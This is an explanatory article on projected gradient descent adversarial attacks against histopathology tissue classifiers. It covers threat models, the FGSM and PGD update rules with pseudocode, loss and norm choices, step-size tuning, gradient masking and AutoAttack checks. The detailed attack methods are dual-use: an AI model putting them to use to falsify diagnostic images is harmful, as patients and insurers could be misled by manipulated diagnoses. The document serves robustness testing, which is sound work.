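# Projected gradient descent attacks on histopathology image classifiers

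## What a tissue-image classifier does and what an attack on it assumes

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a method for finding a small change to an image that makes a neural network misclassify it. It uses the network's gradient, a list of how strongly the output responds to each pixel value, to adjust all the pixels together in many small steps. Researchers developed it on everyday images and since 2019 have applied it to histopathology images, the microscope pictures of tissue from which pathologists diagnose cancer. A successful attack can change the classifier's answer from tumour to normal bowel lining, although the tissue looks the same to a pathologist. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022) names two commercial products that predict the survival of breast and colorectal cancer patients directly from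 slides.

### From glass slide to label

A laboratory preserves tissue in formalin, embeds it in paraffin wax and cuts it into very thin sections. *The importance of stain normalization in colorectal tissue classification with convolutional networks* (2017) uses colorectal sections 2 µm thick. The sections are nearly transparent, so the laboratory stains them with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most other structures pink. Images of tissue stained this way are called H&E images. A scanner then photographs the whole slide, commonly at 0.5 µm per pixel. This whole-slide image is far too large for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into patches.

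A patch of 224 × 224 pixels at 0.5 µm per pixel covers a square of tissue 112 µm wide. To the computer it is an array of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), and an attacker changes these numbers. How much tissue a patch covers depends on both its pixel count and its resolution. Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, attacked 224-pixel patches at 0.25 µm per pixel, which span 56 µm, whereas Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues cut 512-pixel patches that span 256 µm.

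Many pipelines correct the patch's colour before passing it to the network, because two laboratories rarely produce the same colours. *Deep Transfer Learning for Texture Classification in Colorectal Cancer Histology* (2020) lists tissue preparation, staining protocols, the scanner's colour response and the dye's raw materials as causes. A classifier that relies on colour will make mistakes when these change. The Macenko method, the usual remedy in the studies that follow, estimates how much of each dye every pixel contains and redraws the patch with the dye colours of a reference image. When reading an attack study, it matters whether the attacker altered the patch before or after this step, because a perturbation added afterwards enters the network directly, while one added before must still work after the recolouring.

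The network turns the array into one raw score per tissue class. These scores are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k and pₖ is the probability that the model assigns to it. The model labels the image with the most probable class. Suppose a nine-class model gives a tumour patch a logit of 4 for tumour, 2 for normal mucosa and 0 for the other seven classes. The softmax yields 79% for tumour and 11% for normal mucosa. If an attack lowers the tumour logit to 2.5 and raises the normal mucosa logit to 3.5, the probabilities become 23% and 63%, and the label changes to normal mucosa although no logit has moved by more than 1.5. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, because adding the same constant to every logit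 leaves the softmax unchanged.

Cross-entropy measures how wrong the model is about one image. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class, so in the example it rises from 0.23 to 1.46. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the cross-entropy, while the basic PGD attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The standard cross-entropy function in the PyTorch programming library takes logits as input and applies the softmax itself. Some classifiers, including the one in Foote and colleagues' test, already end in a softmax, so feeding their probabilities into that function would apply the softmax twice. This flattens the loss and can make a model look harder to attack than it is.

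A diagnosis usually concerns a whole slide rather than a single patch. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' pipeline classifies 100 random patches from each slide and averages the predictions, so flipping the prediction for one patch would barely change the average.

### The colorectal patches that several studies share

Much of the published testing relies on two sets of colorectal patches that Jakob Nikolas Kather and colleagues released in 2018. The larger set, NCT-CRC-HE-100K, contains 100,000 non-overlapping patches from 86 slides, according to the data record, *100,000 histological images of human colorectal cancer and healthy tissue* (2018). The patches are all 224 pixels wide at 0.5 µm per pixel and colour-normalised with the Macenko method. *CRC-HGD* (2026), which presents a newer dataset, still describes NCT-CRC-HE-100K as one of the most widely used in the field. The smaller set, CRC-VAL-HE-7K,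 has 7,180 patches from 50 other patients, for checking models trained on the first. The larger set is also available without colour normalisation, for testers who want to attack before that step.

Both sets use the same nine classes. The combined counts below come from *Unifying Multiple Foundation Models for Advanced Computational Pathology* (2025).

| Class | In plain words | Patches |
|---|---|---|
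| ADI | fat tissue | 11,745 |
| BACK | background, bare glass without tissue | 11,413 |
| DEB | debris from dead cells | 11,851 |
| LYM | lymphocytes, a type of immune cell | 12,191 |
| MUC | mucus | 9,931 |
| MUS | smooth muscle | 14,128 |
| NORM | normal colon mucosa, the healthy lining of the bowel | 9,504 |
| STR | stroma, the connective tissue around the cancer | 10,867 |
| TUM | the cancer cells themselves (adenocarcinoma epithelium) | 15,550 |

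The classes are only roughly balanced, and according to the data record, a classifier should not be judged by its accuracy on the full set alone. Attack results should also be examined by class because about a tenth of the patches show no tissue, and making a model classify bare glass as mucus has none of the clinical importance of making it classify a tumour as normal.

High accuracy on these data is easy to reach and means less than it seems to. *FHIST* (2022), a benchmark of several histology datasets, reports that the original classifier scored 98.7% on held-out patches from the large set and 94.3% on the 7,180 patches from new patients. Part of the gap may arise because patches from one slide can appear in both the training and held-out sets. *STARC-9* (2025) reports JPEG compression artefacts in NCT-CRC-HE-100K and, in initial experiments, accuracy below 90% when models trained on that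 dataset were tested on independent images from Stanford. Some of a model's accuracy may therefore come from features that no pathologist would use, and an attacker can manipulate those features too.

### Four kinds of classifier

Most of the early attack studies concern convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the patch. The first layers respond to edges and spots of colour, and deeper layers combine these responses into larger patterns such as the outline of a gland. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two standard networks that differ in depth, appear often in these studies. Developers usually start from a version pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and continue training it on tissue images.

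A vision transformer first cuts the patch into small squares, typically 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each square into a vector. Layers of "attention" then let every square exchange information with every other at any distance, whereas an early convolutional layer links only neighbouring pixels. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that the two designs performed about equally well on unaltered slides of kidney cancer, with an AUROC of 0.960 for the convolutional network and 0.958 for the transformer. The two behaved differently under attack, and how far that difference holds up is disputed in much of the later work.

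The third kind of classifier is built on a pathology foundation model, usually a large vision transformer. The developer freezes the pretrained network, runs each patch through it, and keeps the output as a list of features. A linear classifier then computes each logit as a weighted sum of those features. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, used this setup in their tests on the 100,000 colorectal patches. Freezing keeps the network's weights fixed during training, but an attacker can still compute gradients through the network back to the pixels. A perturbation that corrupts the features disrupts every classifier that depends on them.

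A vision-language model can classify a patch without a classifier trained on the nine classes. It has one network for images and another for text, trained together so that a picture and its description end up with similar vectors. The user writes a prompt for each class, such as "an H&E image of normal colon mucosa", and the model picks the prompt whose vector is closest to the image's. The scaled similarities serve as the logits, so a PGD attack works in the same way. PLIP, the pathology model of this kind that researchers have attacked most directly, was trained on 208,414 pathology images with descriptions, mostly from Twitter. Because the prompts affect the scores, a test of PLIP is incomplete unless it states their wording.

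### What the attacker wants and what the attacker has

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. For images, researchers usually require the alteration to be small. If x is the original patch and δ the perturbation, the model receives x + δ. An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives x + δ any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, such as normal mucosa for a tumour patch. The two are equivalent when there are only two classes, as in Foote and colleagues' test of tumour against non-tumour. With nine classes, an untargeted attack can succeed by producing any of eight wrong labels, many of which would make no difference to the patient.

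Wang and colleagues push the foundation model's features away from their original values without steering them towards any class, a looser goal that doesn't fit either description neatly. The resulting wrong predictions scatter across classes, so an attacker who wanted a specific false diagnosis would need a more directed method.

Access matters as much as the goal. In a white-box attack the attacker can read the model's architecture and trained parameters; Kovalev and Voynov (2019), in *Influence of Control Parameters and the Size of Biomedical Image Datasets*, add that some methods also call for the loss function and the training optimiser. In a black-box attack the parameters stay hidden, but the term covers quite different situations. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, trained a second model with the same architecture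 as the victim, attacked that one, and carried the altered images over. Their attacker was ignorant of the weights and well informed about nearly everything else. (Testers who need an official vocabulary can consult the taxonomy that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues published in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues (2020), in *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer*, had much less access to the model. They could only send images to a breast cancer detector and read back its confidence that a dividing cell was present. They couldn't use PGD without gradients, so they changed a single pixel and searched for its best position and colour by trial and error. The search tested 200 candidates per round and took about 44 rounds on average to settle, or roughly 9,000 queries per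 image, whereas PGD often needs a few dozen gradient computations. They report that 91% of their attacks on images with dividing cells pushed the confidence below one half, but this excludes 1,594 searches that stalled at the start. Over all 5,343 images, the share is 64%. The opposite attack, which tried to make the detector see dividing cells in images without them, succeeded on 173 of 80,725 images.

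White-box PGD, which most published tests use, requires more than these definitions suggest. The attacker needs the model, or a copy exact enough to yield the right gradients. *Adversarial Heart Attack* (2021) concedes that such access may be unrealistic for a closed commercial product. A product built on a published foundation model has less of this protection, because only the small classifier on top remains private. The attacker also needs the digital image itself, a requirement that Finlayson and colleagues stress. They contrast PGD with a printed or pasted-in pattern that works on any picture and could even be placed on the camera lens. Lastly, after the scanner saves the original file, someone has to replace it with the altered one before the classifier reads it.

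In a benchmark, the experimenter has the weights, the finished patch and the input to the network in one program. A laboratory may store the uncorrected whole-slide image, then cut it into patches and normalise the colours later, so an outsider would have to plan for both steps. White-box success rates are best read as a measure of the model's weakness in the worst case, and they give little information about how likely an attack is.

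### Proposed motives and known incidents

Finlayson and colleagues make the fullest case that someone might attack a medical image classifier. They start with the financial motive, citing an estimate that medical fraud in the United States amounted to as much as $272 billion in 2011. They imagine a dermatologist who manipulates skin images so that an insurer's software approves needless surgery, a drug company that slightly alters the tumour measurements in its own trial, and an insurer that makes mild eye disease look healthy to avoid paying for operations. They also explain why a cheat might perturb an image instead of substituting another patient's. Retinal scans and X-rays are nearly as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could catch a swap, but a perturbed image would still match the patient.

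None of their scenarios involves pathology, but other papers describe some that do. *Demonstration of an Adversarial Attack Against a Multimodal Vision Language Model* (2024), which describes the attack on PLIP, imagines a payer altering a diagnostic result to deny a claim. Korpihalkola and colleagues suggest ransom, harm to a chosen patient, and a general loss of trust in automated diagnosis.

The damage such an attack could do depends on whether anyone would notice it. A pathologist can look at the slide and overrule a false "normal mucosa" label. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues point out that this check fails for predictions such as a patient's response to therapy, which nobody can determine by looking at the tissue and whose errors surface only later. The incentive arguments seem strongest for these predictions, although the published attacks mostly concern labels that a pathologist could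 verify.

These motives are hypothetical. Finlayson and colleagues cite real frauds, including one by a Florida dermatologist who performed more than three thousand unnecessary procedures, but none involved adversarial images. There appears to be no public record of a confirmed adversarial attack on a pathology system in clinical use. The closest claim is AI Security Wire's *Incident Report*, which describes manipulated chest X-rays at an unnamed NHS trust in May 2026. It does not count as a documented case because it concerns radiology, the site's standing is unclear and the claim lacks independent corroboration.

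Foote and colleagues give a reason to run the test even when no attacker is expected. Compression, rescanning and differences in staining all shift pixel values slightly, and no test set can contain every such shift, so a model that fails under a tiny perturbation is suspect. However, PGD looks for the most damaging direction, and there is no reason to expect a new scanner to shift the pixels that way. Failure under PGD therefore does not establish that a model will fail on ordinary variation.

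### Where the method came from

People were deliberately evading classifiers before deep learning; in the early 2000s, spammers disguised words to get past filters. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to see could alter an image network's answer. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues followed in 2014 with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which finds such a change in a single step. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues made the repeated version, PGD, a standard test and also trained networks on the images it produced. Finlayson and colleagues applied PGD to medical images of the eye, chest and skin in April 2018. A year later Kovalev and Voynov ran what seems to be the first PGD test on histology, using 317,000 tissue images. Only the 125,000 breast patches were H&E images; the ovary and thyroid samples carried an antibody stain. Foote and colleagues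 called their 2021 study of 2,035 breast patches, to the best of their knowledge, the first systematic evaluation of its kind in computational pathology. It came two years after Kovalev and Voynov's study but added a universal perturbation and a blinded pathologist.

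## Building a PGD attack on a tissue classifier

A PGD attack treats misclassification as an optimisation problem in which the unknown is the perturbation δ. In the untargeted form, the attacker looks for the δ that makes the loss as large as possible:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

Here f(x + δ) denotes the network's logits for the altered patch, y is the true class, and L is usually the cross-entropy. The first condition keeps every value within ε of the original, and the second keeps the altered patch a valid image, with values between 0 and 1.

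No formula gives the best δ for a deep network, because the loss rises and falls irregularly as the pixels change. FGSM and PGD both use a linear approximation of the loss instead. FGSM takes a single step to the perturbation limit, while PGD takes a short step, recomputes the approximation, and repeats.

### One step: FGSM

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, can also compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its entry gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as value i increases. For small changes,

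L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

Each value has its own term in the sum and its own limit, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and is as big as the limit allows. This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy derived in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

δ = ε · sign(g)

Suppose three pixel values have the gradient (0.8, −0.1, 0.3) and ε is 0.03. The best perturbation is (0.03, −0.03, 0.03), and the loss should rise by about 0.03 × 1.2 = 0.036. The second value moves as far as the first although its gradient is eight times smaller. Moving it less would not let the other values move further, because ε limits the size of each change and not the number of changes.

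Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a two-class model that applies one weighted sum to the pixels. In a deep network, the gradient changes with the image, so some of the gradient signs computed at the original image may be wrong by the time the perturbation reaches size ε.

### Many steps: PGD

PGD measures the gradient again after each small step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as the multi-step version of FGSM:

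xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(f(xₖ), y)))

The step size α is usually smaller than ε. Π is the projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed range with the nearest point inside it. When the limit is ±ε on every value, projection just clips each value separately.

Their printed formula shows the gradient at x, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same notation for skin, eye and chest images. But the gradient must be computed at the current image xₖ. Code that reused the gradient at the original patch would take every step in the same direction and, if it started from that patch, would produce the same image as FGSM.

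The targeted form computes the loss for the wrong class t that the attacker wants, instead of the true class, and steps down the gradient instead of up.

| | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Class in the loss | true class y | chosen wrong class t |
| Aim | raise L(f(x + δ), y) | lower L(f(x + δ), t) |
| Update | Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(f(xₖ), y))) | Π(xₖ − α · sign(∇L(f(xₖ), t))) |
| Success | any label except y | label t |

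The sign of the gradient step depends on whether the attack is targeted. An untargeted attack on a tumour patch increases the loss for "tumour", while an attack targeting "normal mucosa" decreases the loss for that class. If the code switches to the target class but keeps the untargeted sign, the attack pushes the patch away from normal mucosa and almost never succeeds. A targeted success rate near zero on an undefended model is a reason to check the sign first.

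In pseudocode, the untargeted attack is:

```
input: patch x (values 0 to 1), true class y,
       limit ε, step α, number of steps N

x_adv = clip(x + random values from −ε to +ε, 0, 1)
repeat N times:
    g     = gradient of L(f(x_adv), y) with respect to x_adv
    x_adv = x_adv + α · sign(g)
    x_adv = clip(x_adv, x − ε, x + ε)    # projection
    x_adv = clip(x_adv, 0, 1)            # valid pixel values
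    if the label of x_adv is not y: return x_adv
return "no adversarial example found"
```

Stopping at the first wrong label is enough to show that a patch's label can be changed. Foote and colleagues continued until the model gave the wrong label with sufficient confidence or they reached the step limit. They also added the gradient itself, multiplied by a learning rate, instead of using only its sign. A raw-gradient step is very small where the gradient is small, so its success depends more on the learning rate. A signed step changes every value by α unless its gradient is exactly zero.

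### Three pixel values by hand

For example, an attack might start from three values in a patch, (0.90, 0.50, 0.995), with ε = 0.03, α = 0.02 and no random start. The first value may range from 0.87 to 0.93 and the second from 0.47 to 0.53. The ε limit would let the third reach 1.025, but valid pixel values cannot exceed 1.

| Step | Update signs | After the step | After projection to ±ε | After clipping to 0–1 |
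|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (+, −, +) | (0.92, 0.48, 1.015) | (0.92, 0.48, 1.015) | (0.92, 0.48, 1.00) |
| 2 | (+, −, +) | (0.94, 0.46, 1.02) | (0.93, 0.47, 1.02) | (0.93, 0.47, 1.00) |
| 3 | (+, +, +) | (0.95, 0.49, 1.02) | (0.93, 0.49, 1.02) | (0.93, 0.49, 1.00) |

Projection changes nothing in the first step, because no value has moved more than 0.03. It pulls the first two values back to the edge of their range in the second step, and the first value again in the third. Clipping changes the third value in every step.

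The final perturbation is (0.03, −0.01, 0.005). FGSM would have stopped at (0.93, 0.47, 1.00), the point PGD reached after two steps. The gradient for the second value had changed sign there, so PGD increased that value again. The third value could rise by only 0.005 before reaching 1.00, a sixth of the nominal limit. The same happens across much of an H&E patch that shows bare glass or fat, where the pixels are nearly white and can barely get brighter.

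### Set the limit before input normalisation

Before pixel values from 0 to 1 enter most networks, the code subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation. This input normalisation is a fixed rescaling, unrelated to stain normalisation. Networks pretrained on ImageNet usually use a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229 for the red channel.

An attacker who applies ε = 0.03 after this rescaling changes the real red value by at most 0.03 × 0.229 ≈ 0.007, so the test is more than four times weaker than its stated limit. Clipping the rescaled array to the range 0 to 1 causes the opposite problem, a change that is too large. Rescaled values of 0 and 1 correspond to real red values of 0.485 and 0.714, so this clipping forces every red value into that range. White glass and pale pink tissue would become identical in the red channel. The classifier might well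 fail, but the cause would be a gross colour change far beyond ε.

The simplest remedy is to make input normalisation the first layer of f, so that the attack handles only ordinary pixel values and the gradient passes through the rescaling automatically. A published ε is hard to interpret unless the paper states its units. Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, used ε = 0.1 on small photographs whose preprocessed values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so their 0.1 isn't a tenth of the pixel range. Converting between the 0 to 1 scale and grey levels is a separate step.

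### The loss

Cross-entropy is the usual choice because training code already contains it. It takes every class into account, and its gradient has a simple form:

∇L = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σᵢ≠y pᵢ∇zᵢ

The attack therefore lowers the true class's logit and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities. This loss can fail when the model is extremely confident. Multiplying all the model's logits by 100 changes neither its labels nor the perturbations needed to change them. But in the earlier example, with logits of 4 for tumour, 2 for normal mucosa and 0 for the rest, the probability of normal mucosa falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Every term in the gradient is then zero, and so are the signs, so PGD doesn't move and the model appears robust even if it isn't.

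Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this on a published defence for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, so PGD was ineffective. After they divided the logits by a constant, which changes no predictions, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the defence's robustness.

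The score margin avoids probabilities and works on the logits directly:

margin = maxᵢ≠y zᵢ − z_y

The margin loss, which is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, is positive exactly when the model gives a wrong label. In the tissue example, the attack raises it from 2 − 4 = −2 to 3.5 − 2.5 = +1. Its gradient doesn't shrink as the model becomes more confident, but it considers only the highest-scoring wrong class, which may change from one step to the next. With two classes, the gradients of cross-entropy and the margin point in the same direction, so a signed attack takes identical steps with either loss unless rounding sets the cross-entropy gradient to zero.

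Croce and Hein also divide the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, and call the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For the original tissue example, DLR is −0.5, even when all the logits are multiplied by 100. In their comparison across defended models, accuracy under attack was up to 21 percentage points higher with the plain margin than with DLR, and never more than 5 points lower; lower accuracy means a stronger attack. DLR needs at least three classes, and its targeted form, which also uses the fourth-highest logit, needs at least four, so neither works on a tumour versus non-tumour classifier.

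A feature-distance loss requires no labels and no knowledge of the classifier on top of the foundation model. If φ(x) is the list of features that the foundation model computes, the attacker maximises ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖², as Wang and colleagues did in effect. However, the features may move in a direction that doesn't affect the classifier's output. The attack needs a random start because at δ = 0 the distance is at its minimum and the gradient is zero, so the attack would never leave the original patch. An attacker who wants a specific diagnosis could instead minimise the distance to the features of a real patch with that diagnosis, such as normal mucosa.

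### The loss for a vision-language model

For PLIP and similar models, the loss uses the scaled similarities between patch and prompts as logits. Let u(x) be the vector that the image network computes from the patch, and v₁ to v₉ the vectors that the text network computes from the nine class prompts. Then

zₖ = s · cos(u(x), vₖ)

L(x, t) = −log( exp(z_t) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) )

The cosine similarity between the image and text vectors lies between −1 and 1, and the model multiplies it by a fixed scale s. A targeted attack lowers the loss L(x, t), where t is the prompt for normal mucosa, while an untargeted attack raises the loss for the true class's prompt. The text vectors don't depend on the patch, so the tester computes them once and backpropagates only through the image network.

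Suppose s is 100 and the patch has a similarity of 0.30 to the tumour prompt, 0.27 to normal mucosa and 0.20 to each of the other seven. The softmax gives 95% for tumour and 5% for normal mucosa. If the attack lowers the first similarity to 0.28 and raises the second to 0.29, the probability of normal mucosa rises to 73%. If a tester forgets the scale, the predicted labels stay the same but the loss is much flatter. All nine probabilities then lie between about 11% and 12%, so an untargeted attack pushes the patch nearly as hard toward each of the seven unlikely classes as toward normal mucosa.

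*Demonstration of an Adversarial Attack Against a Multimodal Vision Language Model* describes a targeted PGD attack on PLIP and plots its success at each step up to the tenth. The paper doesn't state the loss formula, ε or the step size, all of which another laboratory would need to repeat the test.

### The distance limit

The ±ε limit on each value is an L∞ limit, which restricts the largest single change. Other limits restrict the perturbation as a whole, and each needs its own way of bringing δ back into range after a step.

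| Limit | What it restricts | How to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | the largest change to any value | clip every entry of δ to ±ε |
| L2 | the square root of the summed squares | if δ is too long, multiply all of it by one factor |
| L1 | the sum of the absolute changes | shrink every entry by the same amount, setting small ones to zero |
| L0 | the number of pixels changed | alter only a chosen set of pixels |

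Foote and colleagues tried all four norms on breast patches. For L0, they updated only the pixels with the largest gradients. This set must stay the same throughout the run, or the total number of altered pixels will grow with each step. For L1, they rescaled the whole perturbation until its mean absolute value met the limit. This satisfies the limit but doesn't give the nearest allowed point, so it isn't a true projection.

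L∞ suits a first test because a given limit means the same thing for any patch size, and because most published attacks use it, which makes results easier to compare. An L2 limit lets the attack concentrate its changes in some areas, such as the nuclei, and leave the stroma alone. For L2, the attacker computes each step by dividing the gradient by its length instead of taking signs. An L0 limit lets the attacker alter only a few pixels, as in the one-pixel attack. None of these measures matches what a pathologist notices, and Mądry and colleagues call for better measures of visual similarity.

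The same numerical limit allows very different changes depending on the norm. A perturbation that changes all 150,528 values of a 224-pixel patch by 0.03 has an L2 length of 0.03 × √150,528 ≈ 11.6. An L2 limit of 0.5 allows a change of only about 0.0013 per value if the attack spreads it evenly. Some papers give the root-mean-square change instead of the L2 length, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). For a patch of this size, the L2 length is 388 times the root-mean-square change.

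### Step size, number of steps and random starts

The steps together must be able to reach the edge of the range. With ε = 0.03 and no random start, ten steps of 0.001 move a value by at most 0.01, which is a third of the stated limit. Very large steps can jump from one edge of the range to the other without settling. Croce and Hein compared fixed steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 defended models. The best fixed setting was most often ε/4 with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

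Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with a step size of 2ε and checks progress at set points, which are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a 100-step run. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. It does the same if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and the step size wasn't halved at that check. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD did better than the best of six ordinary PGD settings on 32 of the 43 models. This makes it a good choice for testers who don't want to tune the step size for each tissue classifier.

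The right number of steps depends on the model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for researchers who test defences, suggests doubling the number and checking whether the attack succeeds more often. For everyday photographs with a limit of 8/255, it says white-box attacks should settle within 100 or 1,000 steps, although attacking one defence took a million. It adds that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. More steps don't always make the attack stronger, because the loss often levels off early at a poor value when the step size is wrong.

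A published comparison of attacks should change one setting at a time. Xu and colleagues describe PGD as repeating until it converges, but they ran their first attack for one step at ε = 2/255 and their second for four steps at ε = 4/255. Accuracy fell further under the second attack, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the larger limit and how much from the extra steps.

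Random starts help because the gradient at the original patch may be zero or misleading. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several handwritten digits and small photographs. The runs ended at many different perturbations with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. This suggests that a few starts are enough for an ordinary network, but they may not be enough for one with an unusual defence. The checklist reports that at least ten starts work well. A patch counts as broken if the attack succeeds from any start. Running the basic iterative method as a second attack adds little, because it is nearly the same as PGD without the random start.

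Choosing the target class can also help more than adding starts. An untargeted attack may push a patch towards a wrong class it can't reach when another is close by. With nine tissue classes, the tester can run one targeted attack towards each of the eight wrong labels and count the patch as broken if any of them succeeds. In Croce and Hein's tests on photographs, the targeted version of the DLR attack was stronger than the untargeted one on 35 of 36 models.

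### How a weak test shows itself

A low success rate can mean that the classifier is robust or that the attack failed to find errors that exist. A common reason for failure is gradient masking, in which the model can still be fooled but its gradient doesn't lead to the images that fool it. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six completely and the seventh partly. Several comparisons can reveal gradient masking even when its cause is unknown.

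PGD should do at least as well as FGSM, because many small steps can reach everything that one large step can. If FGSM does better, PGD may be stuck or have a poor step size. On kidney-cancer tiles, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that FGSM slightly outperformed PGD against BiT, a larger relative of ResNet, at all three of their small perturbation limits. At ε = 0.00075, FGSM succeeded on 35.56% of the 450 tiles and PGD on 33.78%, a difference of eight tiles. At the other two limits, the difference was one or two tiles. These differences are too small to overturn their results, but they suggest that their PGD was not at full strength.

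Defences sometimes fail this check because of how the results are counted. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) includes a reply from the developers of Sabre, a defence that had failed it, who argued that iterative attacks would have won if the attacks had altered only images the model already classified correctly. Correcting one line of code broke Sabre, as the paper's subtitle states.

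If a black-box attack beats a white-box one, this suggests that the white-box attack is faulty, because an attacker with the gradients can do everything that an attacker without them can. In Croce and Hein's tests, one defended model kept an accuracy of 32% under the strongest gradient-based attack but 20% under a black-box search. The comparison should be patch by patch, because two attacks with the same average success rate may succeed on different patches. Random noise is a cruder check. If any of 100,000 random perturbations within ε causes an error that PGD missed, the PGD attack needs fixing.

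**Success stays below 100% however large ε grows.** At ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn every patch into the same flat grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing. At ε = 1 the attacker can replace any patch with any other. The success rate should also never fall as ε rises, because a larger ε still allows every smaller change. When Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues raised ε from 0.0015 to 0.1, their PGD success against an undefended ResNet rose only from 50% to 64%. No attack on their undefended models passed 65% at ε = 0.1.

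The way success is counted may again be part of the reason. If a test attacks only the tiles that the model initially classifies correctly but divides by all tiles, the success rate can't exceed the model's original accuracy. At ε = 0.1, two quite different attacks in their study had the same success rate as each other on each of the three networks (54.89%, 58.00% and 55.78%), which would fit such a ceiling. A tester should check which denominator the test uses before looking for a fault in the gradients.

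If adding steps still raises the success rate, the attack hasn't converged, and the reported rate is only a lower bound. Plotting the loss for a single patch after every step often shows why. In an untargeted attack, the loss should mostly rise and then level off. If it jumps up and down, a smaller step size may help.

Tissue pipelines can mask gradients by accident. JPEG compression rounds numbers, and rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so if the attacker alters the patch before this step, PGD has no useful gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues run the real step forwards but substitute a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient. Where the step barely changes the image, the approximation can be "output equals input". The gradients are then slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. Macenko normalisation may change the colours too much for this shortcut.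 In that case, the attacker can hold the estimated dye colours fixed while computing the gradient, which leaves a smooth formula. If the pipeline rotates or crops patches at random, the attacker averages the gradient over several random versions at each step.

### AutoAttack and Square Attack as checks

Square Attack tests for masking directly because it uses no gradients. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) designed it as a random search that picks a random square region of the image, shifts its colours as far as ε allows, and keeps the change if the model's scores move towards an error. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, so the search begins with large blocks and ends with fine adjustments (*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, 2022). The attack judges each change by the score margin with its sign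 reversed, z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ (*On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, 2024). The attack works with two classes as well as nine, but the model must return scores, not just a label.

AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble, combines Square Attack with three white-box attacks: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD with targeted DLR loss, and FAB (fast adaptive boundary), which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Each white-box run takes 100 steps, and Square Attack can query the model up to 5,000 times. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

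AutoAttack's four attacks are useful together because they can expose different weaknesses. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0% under the same method with targeted DLR, so the first attack alone would have made it look robust. Across 49 defended models, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and by more than 10 percentage points in 13. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test that can be supplemented with attacks designed for a particular defence.

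AutoAttack's default settings suit models with ten or more classes. A nine-class tissue model has only eight wrong labels, so the tester must lower the number of target classes from nine to eight. The three kidney-cancer subtypes that Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used are too few for the targeted difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, and a two-class tumour detector has too few classes for any form of DLR. The tester can replace the DLR attack with Auto-PGD on the score margin and keep the other attacks in AutoAttack.

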